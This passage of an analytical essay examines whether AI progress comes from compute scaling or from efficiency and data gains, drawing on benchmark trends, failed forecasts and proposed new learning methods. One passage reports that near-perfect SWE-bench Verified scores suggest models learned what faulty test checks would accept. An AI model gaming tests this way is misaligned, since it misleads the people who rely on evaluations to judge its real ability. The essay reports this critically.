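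Total power capacity can't keep growing at its recent rate either. It rose from an estimated 10.3 to 27.3 gigawatts in the year to the third quarter of 2025. These estimates are based on chips sold, so they include chips that don't yet have a building or a grid connection, and they multiply the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. Four more years of such growth would take capacity to about 1,500 gigawatts, nearly 50 times New York's peak demand. Growth in compute will therefore almost certainly slow before 2030 unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

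TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly every leading AI chip, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) lead production of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies these chips with data. Stanford HAI notes that new competitors would need decades of expertise, specialised equipment and a great deal of capital. AI companies therefore can't increase the supply quickly by spending more.

Progress doesn't always require a larger training run. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved about as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times the compute. With a gain that large, OpenAI could use less compute for training and still get a better model, though users then paid for more inference compute.

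### How researchers measure efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually measure it as the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Its central estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement each year that people usually round to 3-fold. The statistical model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If laboratories with more compute also had better methods, it could attribute gains to the wrong cause. Epoch AI cites an argument by the researcher Parker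 Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models on one scale using results from 38 benchmarks, then related each model's capability to its training compute:

C = k log F + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The estimated value of k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points of capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 points a year. Getting the same increase from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year.

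The frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year, so efficiency accounted for a little over half of the progress. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year and b kept rising at the same rate, the frontier would gain about 0.37 points a year, a third less. If compute stopped growing, the gain would be about 0.3 points a year.

These central figures are uncertain because k came from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. A lower k means that compute does less to raise capability, so more of the progress must come from efficiency. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20-fold. Across the families, the estimated gain ranged from 1- to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

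Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got higher figures in 2025 by picking a level of capability and measuring how quickly the compute needed to match it fell in later models. This method makes fewer assumptions but often has only a handful of models to work with. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the annual gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

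| Estimate | Central gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, median of the measurements | 16-fold | – |
| Scher, overall judgment | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a published range of 3- to 60-fold, drawing partly on Scher's work. The high figures mostly describe developers catching up to existing models, which they can do by copying published methods and training on text that stronger models wrote. A developer trying to build the first model at a new level can't rely on those shortcuts as much, so Scher's rate is a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move without more compute.

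### Gains that appear only at scale

The worked example treated compute and efficiency as independent, but some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

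They then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the trend to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP gave a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers. Switching from Kaplan's split between parameters and text to Hoffmann's added another 3.7-fold gain.

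These two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. The full reconstruction came to a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate unexplained. The improvements that worked equally well at all sizes together gave only about a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which used an earlier version of the results, converts that to about 9% a year.

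Measured efficiency can rise for years after a single invention. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, modern transformers' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because developers train larger models. Their advantage over a standard transformer stays constant at twofold. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. If budgets grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same relationship would raise the advantage over the LSTM by about 15% a year, and if budgets were flat, the advantage would not rise.

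*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually level off however good the algorithms became. Forethought considers a milder case in which algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. A 3-fold annual gain would then fall to about 1.7-fold, and a hundredfold increase in effective compute would take more than eight years.

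The evidence for a strong effect is still limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the LSTM results to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger than those they tested, so a small error in the slope could change the estimate a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms.

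Developers might also look for different improvements if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they would develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. An advance as important as the transformer could still be hard to find. An idea that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable in a small test, and Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who has found that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

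### Is algorithmic progress really better data?

Better training data may explain much of the gain credited to algorithms. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by model design alone, because the two designs are fairly similar. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that it is misleading to call all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress". Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text aimed at the skills they want models to learn.

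Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, pairing old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text. Each run used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Comparing losses would not have worked, because some text is easier to predict.

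At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, not the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two, so the savings must overlap. That is a gain of 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate for pre-training.

This is better evidence about causes than a fit to published models, because Patel and Han controlled what changed. But a small model can learn only a limited amount, so filtering out useless text may help it more than it would help a frontier model. Many design improvements also did more to make large runs possible than to save compute, for example by keeping training stable. The easy questions may have favoured particular collections too. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than a much smaller collection of web pages.

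If data has produced most of the gain, developers could keep improving efficiency without larger training runs, but only while they can find or make better text. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. The person who shared Millidge's essay online expects progress to slow between 2028 and 2031, when chip makers will have to build new factories and developers will run out of data.

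Saving compute does not necessarily save data, and can even require more of it. The change from Kaplan's scaling advice to Hoffmann's was one of the two largest efficiency gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, but Hoffmann's model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on the same compute by training on almost five times as much text. A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by using only part of its network for each token, without reducing the number of tokens it reads. Strict filtering reduces the amount of text a model trains on, but the developer has to start with a larger collection.

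Forethought describes software progress as reaching the same capabilities with less compute and less data. That may be right, but the estimates above measure only compute. Ho and his co-authors tried to separate the two, and Epoch AI reports that most of the gain seemed to come from better use of data. Ho calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting method sometimes reversed the result. A developer short of text therefore can't assume that a 3-fold gain in compute efficiency means it needs only a third as much text.

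### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Her main evidence is that small models now routinely outperform much larger predecessors. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. According to Dubach, Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She had questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which examined rules that single out models by their training compute.

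These comparisons are strong evidence against judging a model by its number of parameters, but weaker evidence against scaling compute, because training a small model can still take a lot of compute. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher was 35 times as large but took only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers can increase training compute by training small models on more text, without making them larger.

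Small models also often learn from larger ones through distillation, which Kim and colleagues used to turn an ensemble into a single model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. The teacher still had to be trained first, so the two models together took more compute than the teacher alone. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it can't easily produce a model better than the best available teacher.

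*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found support for both sides in data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Three of its findings fit Hooker's argument. Across all the models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Even among models from the same developer, the more efficient ones got about 41 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold.

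At the frontier, however, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. Gains shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period, while the compute used by the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. They conclude that frontier progress could slow significantly if growth in compute slows.

That 5,000-fold increase exaggerates how fast the frontier grew. It compares GPT-4.5 with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, a model OpenAI had already released. If training compute grew 5-fold a year, it would increase only 25-fold in two years. The data also end before most reasoning models came out, and these improved quickly without a comparable increase in pre-training. Mertens and colleagues make a good case that compute has mattered more at the frontier than below it, but their estimate of 80% to 90% is probably too high for the period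 after their data end.

### Are AI systems getting cheaper to use?

The price of a given level of AI capability is falling roughly five- to tenfold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Some of this comes from cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the remaining improvement in inference efficiency is close to the improvement in pre-training efficiency. The agreement between these two different measures is some evidence that the gains are real.

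People who always use the best model may see costs rise instead. Stanford HAI cites estimates that GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting used about 21.9 watt-hours to answer a medium-length prompt, compared with 1.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A newer model may also take on longer tasks or write more reasoning before it answers. If the price per token fell to a fifth, a task that took 30 times as many tokens would cost six times as much. Someone repeating last year's task with a small new model would still save money.

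Answers that require a lot of compute can also slow progress in training, since both use the same chips and power. Stanford HAI notes that within months of a model's release, answering queries can use more energy than training it did. If users want longer reasoning and agents that work for hours, developers will have to choose between serving them and training the next model. The largest training runs could then grow more slowly even as total computing capacity keeps growing.

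## Does the record of AI progress show that scaling is failing?

People have often predicted that AI progress would soon stall, and several of these predictions are old enough to check. "Scaling is failing" can mean that larger training runs no longer improve models enough to justify their cost, or that AI as a whole has stopped improving quickly. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because developers can find other ways to improve their models.

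### Four predictions and what happened next

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT and other universities found that progress in all five fields they examined, including image recognition and translation, depended heavily on extra compute. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, the team estimated that halving the error rate in image recognition took more than 500 times the compute. The best systems at the time mislabelled about 11.5% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, and the team calculated that cutting this to 5% would take a $100 billion training run. They concluded that further progress would need much more efficient methods.

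Nobody has reached a 5% error rate on ImageNet. The best published systems have been stuck at about 9% since 2022, but this is a poor test of the forecast because most researchers moved on to other problems. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's test photographs are wrong, so even a perfect system would probably miss the target. Thompson's team were right that progress would take far more compute and better methods, but too pessimistic about what companies would pay. The $725 billion that four companies plan to spend in 2026 would cover seven such runs, though they need most of it for other things.

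In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, Gary Marcus suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns, and argued that larger models were becoming more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had trained with much more compute than its predecessors. According to the company's technical report, GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU's exam questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the error rate fell from 14.5% to 4.7%.

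Marcus was therefore wrong about the near future, although he had hedged the claim. He was right that models would keep stating falsehoods fluently. He also recommended combining neural networks with older, rule-based methods, and he has since cited models that write and run programs as vindication.

The third prediction came from news reports about Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model. In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees didn't find it reliably better at programming. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and published these scores alongside it:

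| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, but OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months. The reports about Orion were broadly accurate, but many readers wrongly took them as a sign that AI progress was stalling. OpenAI had previewed its reasoning model o1 two months before the reports. By the time GPT-4.5 came out, the small reasoning model o3-mini already scored higher on all three tests.

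GPT-5 then disappointed many people in August 2025. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Part of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-5 with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had released several stronger models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so each step looked small. By Epoch AI's measure of overall capability, about two thirds of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already arrived with o1. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, at least on tasks that researchers can score.

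### One scale for many tests

That comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method Ho and colleagues used to compare models across benchmarks. Any single test is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI therefore estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every test, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

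METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures progress differently. Its staff time skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then record which ones a model completes. They fit a curve to the results, which one can write as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon", h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It describes how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may need much more or much less time than a person. A user who needs 80% reliability has to choose shorter tasks, only a quarter as long as h if s is 1.

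| Model | Release | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
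| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 2026, put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose about 16 points a year. The differences between these rates probably mean little. The points have no fixed meaning outside the index, so a steady 15 points a year doesn't show that models become more useful by the same amount each year. But if developers were reaching a limit, the index should have started rising more slowly by now.

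METR's time horizons grew even faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that they had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (roughly 3.6-fold growth a year), but about every 89 days since 2024 (roughly 17-fold). In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

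Nobody can say reliably whether that growth continued through 2026, because METR has too few tasks long enough to test the best models. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. Suppose the set had only ten tasks of about 20 hours. A model that completed five of them would have a horizon of 20 hours. If it completed one more, perhaps by luck, its horizon would rise to 30 hours under the formula with s at 1. To measure longer horizons, METR needs many more long tasks, and it has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

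### From 5% to 97.6% in mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. Specialists wrote the problems to resemble research, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

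The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. Removing faulty problems raises scores, but by far too little to explain this rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would still have solved less than 9% of the sound ones.

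A bigger concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which could have helped Astra. The result would be more convincing if another company's model matched it on problems that only Epoch AI has seen. Even then, solving problems with known answers is a narrower skill than choosing a good research question.

### Where progress looks slower

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, gives the most direct evidence of slower progress in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). On his reading, OpenAI's models made little progress during 2026 on tasks taken from the company's real research. These tasks are closer to valuable work than exam questions, and developers can't train on public discussion of them. But they come from one company, and scores on a hard test can stay flat for some time before rising quickly, as they did on Tier 4. Naam's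 observation is better evidence that benchmark scores overstate progress in research than that models have stopped improving.

Stanford HAI's AI Index also found large differences between skills. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of real-world computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. But robots succeeded in only 12% of real household tasks such as folding clothes, and models still had trouble with financial analysis and multi-step plans. *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the Index's chapter on capabilities, adds that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. On tests of professional work in tax, mortgages, corporate finance and law, models scored between 60% and 90%.

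Some of the fastest gains may also be partly illusory. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote good code but had never seen the test would probably fail many of those 82 and score not far above 84%. Scores near 100% therefore suggest that models had learned what the faulty checks would accept, so the test exaggerates their real gains in coding. OpenAI did find that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

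### Faster progress inside Anthropic

The most important new measurement since October 2026 points towards acceleration. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

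The estimate depends a good deal on which models METR counted. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

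The record also looks different when unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, but he argues that internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The exclusion of unreleased models may also explain why the Epoch index, which relies on models that outsiders can test, shows no clear acceleration in 2026.

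Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The exact figure of 1.9 is therefore weak evidence. But METR did see the redacted evidence, and its findings would be hard to reconcile with a hidden slowdown at Anthropic.

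### Was it scaling?

None of this shows that scaling alone caused the progress. Since 2023, developers have increased pre-training compute, improved their data, added reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and invented better methods. Because these changes happened together, the steady progress has many possible explanations.

Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year. The trend looks the same whether compute contributes 12 of those points and better methods 3, or the reverse. The two cases differ only when growth in compute stops, after which progress falls to 3 points a year in the first case and 12 in the second. A company deciding whether to build another data centre needs to know which case is right, but it can't learn this from the trend alone.

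Researchers can learn more from cases where one cause changed more than the others. GPT-4.5 is the best public example, because OpenAI built it mainly by scaling up pre-training. It correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and about 15% for o3-mini. But o3-mini, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, was far ahead on competition mathematics. So the bigger pre-training run still added a lot of knowledge, while reinforcement learning improved multi-step reasoning much more, for less money. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the three models also differed in size, data and age. But it fits the Orion reports well, because the people who were disappointed had hoped for better programming and reasoning.

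METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it guesses that about 80% came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. Compute may still have mattered, because Anthropic kept increasing its training compute and METR's finding concerns only the acceleration.

Statistical estimates differ on how much AI progress comes from compute and how much from efficiency. Ho and colleagues attribute a little over half to efficiency, while Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% to compute. Patel and Han ran a controlled experiment, but only on small models. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on frontier models, such as training a 2024 recipe with a 2026 budget. To run one, a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it expected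 to be worse than its current one.

Critics of scaling can't conclude that pre-training had failed just because developers needed reinforcement learning to get from GPT-4o to o3-mini. Reinforcement learning builds on what a model learns in pre-training. A new method can also make scaling more valuable by giving developers another good way to use compute.

### Two Stanford reports

Two reports connected with Stanford disagree less about AI progress than they seem to. The AI Index concluded in 2026 that "AI capability is not plateauing" but accelerating, as quoted in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. Seven months later, the AI100 panel judged that scaling is running into shortages of data and compute. The AI Index's conclusion is mostly about results, such as test scores and adoption, while the panel's is about the resources that produced them. Results can keep improving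 for years while those resources get more expensive, especially if developers find better ways to use them.

According to Constantin, the 12 members of the AI100 panel think the next phase of AI will rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. One member, Sara Hooker, had already argued that the link between training compute and performance was weakening. The first takeaway on Smith's list from the panel is that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and inference compute. That shift would change what developers scale, but they might need as many chips as before, since long reasoning and training small models on a lot of text also take plenty of compute.

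The panel's outlook is also less gloomy than the headlines about it. In its final takeaway, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel doesn't say how likely that is, and it has reason to be careful. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announces a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, says he would revisit the previous panel's 2021 predictions and ask why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

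## Does further progress need a new learning method, and could AI find it?

Researchers who agree that today's models learn inefficiently disagree about what to do next. Some want a new learning method. Others think companies can automate most common work with current methods, because they can spread the cost of wasteful training over billions of uses. A third group expects AI systems built with current methods to discover a better one.

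### Why some researchers want a new method

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, made the case for a new method in a 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because they knew that more data and compute would produce a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But pre-training data are finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He therefore expects researchers to go back to trying ideas, this time with very big computers.

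His main complaint is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. He says models are like the first student, but more extreme. He also suspects that developers choose RL tasks that resemble well-known tests. This could explain why a model can get excellent test scores but still introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, and then bring back the first.

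Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text can't teach a system how the physical world works. Chollet thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but poor at putting together exact new procedures. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate what people wrote and then stop learning, while animals keep learning from the results of their actions all their lives.

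Sutton has some experimental support. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The network gradually lost its ability to learn, and its accuracy fell from as high as 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a simple linear model would score. Resetting a few rarely used units during training prevented the decline.

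### Four proposed changes and their results

Sutskever's example of a better method is a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game. If a value function showed after a thousand steps that a model's approach to a proof was hopeless, the model could learn immediately not to start that way. This would give RL more of the feedback per attempt that Ord found it lacked. But Sutskever says a value function would only speed up learning that could happen without it, and he considers poor generalisation the more basic problem.

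LeCun proposes training networks to predict abstract representations. A network trained to fill in the missing pixels of a partly hidden video has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree, which is impossible. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network turns the visible and hidden parts into lists of numbers, and another predicts the hidden part's list from the visible part's. The lists can leave out the leaves and keep the fact that a car is turning left. Designers have to prevent the first network from producing the same list for everything, which would make prediction easy but useless.

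Meta tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The model trained on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then control arms in two unfamiliar laboratories by predicting the results of possible movements and choosing the movement whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed new objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time. This took very little robot data, but a million hours of video is about 170 years of waking life, and moving a cup is a simple task, so the model is still far from learning as efficiently as a person.

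Chollet favours program search, in which a system looks for a short program that reproduces the examples. Such a program can be exact, and the system can build it from pieces it already has. But with 50 possible instructions, there are almost 10¹⁷ ten-step programs, too many to try one by one, so the system needs a neural network to guide the search.

DreamCoder (Ellis and colleagues, 2021) saved pieces of its successful programs as new instructions. Given 60 formulas from physics and mathematics, it first learned operations on vectors and then used them to find 93% of the formulas. In 2025, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer built SOAR, which used language models to write programs for ARC puzzles and then trained the models on their own attempts. Failed attempts were useful training data too, because a program that fails on one puzzle is still a correct answer to some other puzzle. SOAR solved 52%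 of a public set of puzzles from ARC's first version. Program search works best where a computer can check an answer exactly, and it is hard to imagine a short program for a task like recognising sarcasm.

The fourth idea is to learn the learning rule itself, the procedure that changes an agent's parameters after each experience. People normally write this rule. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind used a separate neural network as the rule. They trained many agents on different games with this rule, then adjusted the network so that the agents learned better. The rule discovered using 57 Atari games beat every human-designed rule on those games. It also beat several leading algorithms on games not used to discover it.

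Of the four experiments, this one is the best evidence that a machine can find a better learning method, although people set up the search and the games gave constant, easily obtained feedback. None of these experiments tested whether a system could learn language, or a profession, from the amount of data a person gets.

### Companies founded on the bet

Investors have put a lot of money into the search for such a method. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", independent AI research companies, which were founded over two years and had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial offering, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Not all of them are working on new learning methods, and even their combined funding is only about 3% of the $725 billion that four large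 companies plan to spend in 2026, mostly on infrastructure for existing methods.

SSI is the most valuable of the companies betting on a new method, at about $32 billion. It had no product and gave no public demonstration in its first two years, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested an undisclosed amount in SSI after getting rare access to SSI's research, and that NVIDIA chips would increase SSI's compute tenfold. The announcement quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up". Singh gives SSI's total funding as $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. NVIDIA's investment is some evidence that SSI's research is promising, but NVIDIA also gains a customer for its chips.

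The startup Flapping Airplanes wants to train models "without ingesting half the internet". The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company raised $180 million in January 2026 and was considering replacing gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its loss. It later raised another $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*. The technical work described in that article is software that keeps graphics processors busier, which would save compute but wouldn't reduce the data a model needs. Asher Spector, one of the founders, said that a model a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to deploy in the economy. This seems much too strong, since companies would still have to connect the model to their systems and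 check its work.

Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. The Decoder reported in January that he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. AMI Labs has the best public evidence for its approach, because Meta had already published the JEPA experiments. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to combine program search with neural networks.

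Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, announced $110 million in funding in November for AI that keeps learning on the job. Its system studies a company's data and workflows, then proposes changes to a model's instructions and tools, and sometimes to its parameters. A person must approve each change. The system addresses Sutton's complaint that models stop learning, but the announcement gives no measurements of how well it works.

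### Why wasteful training can still pay

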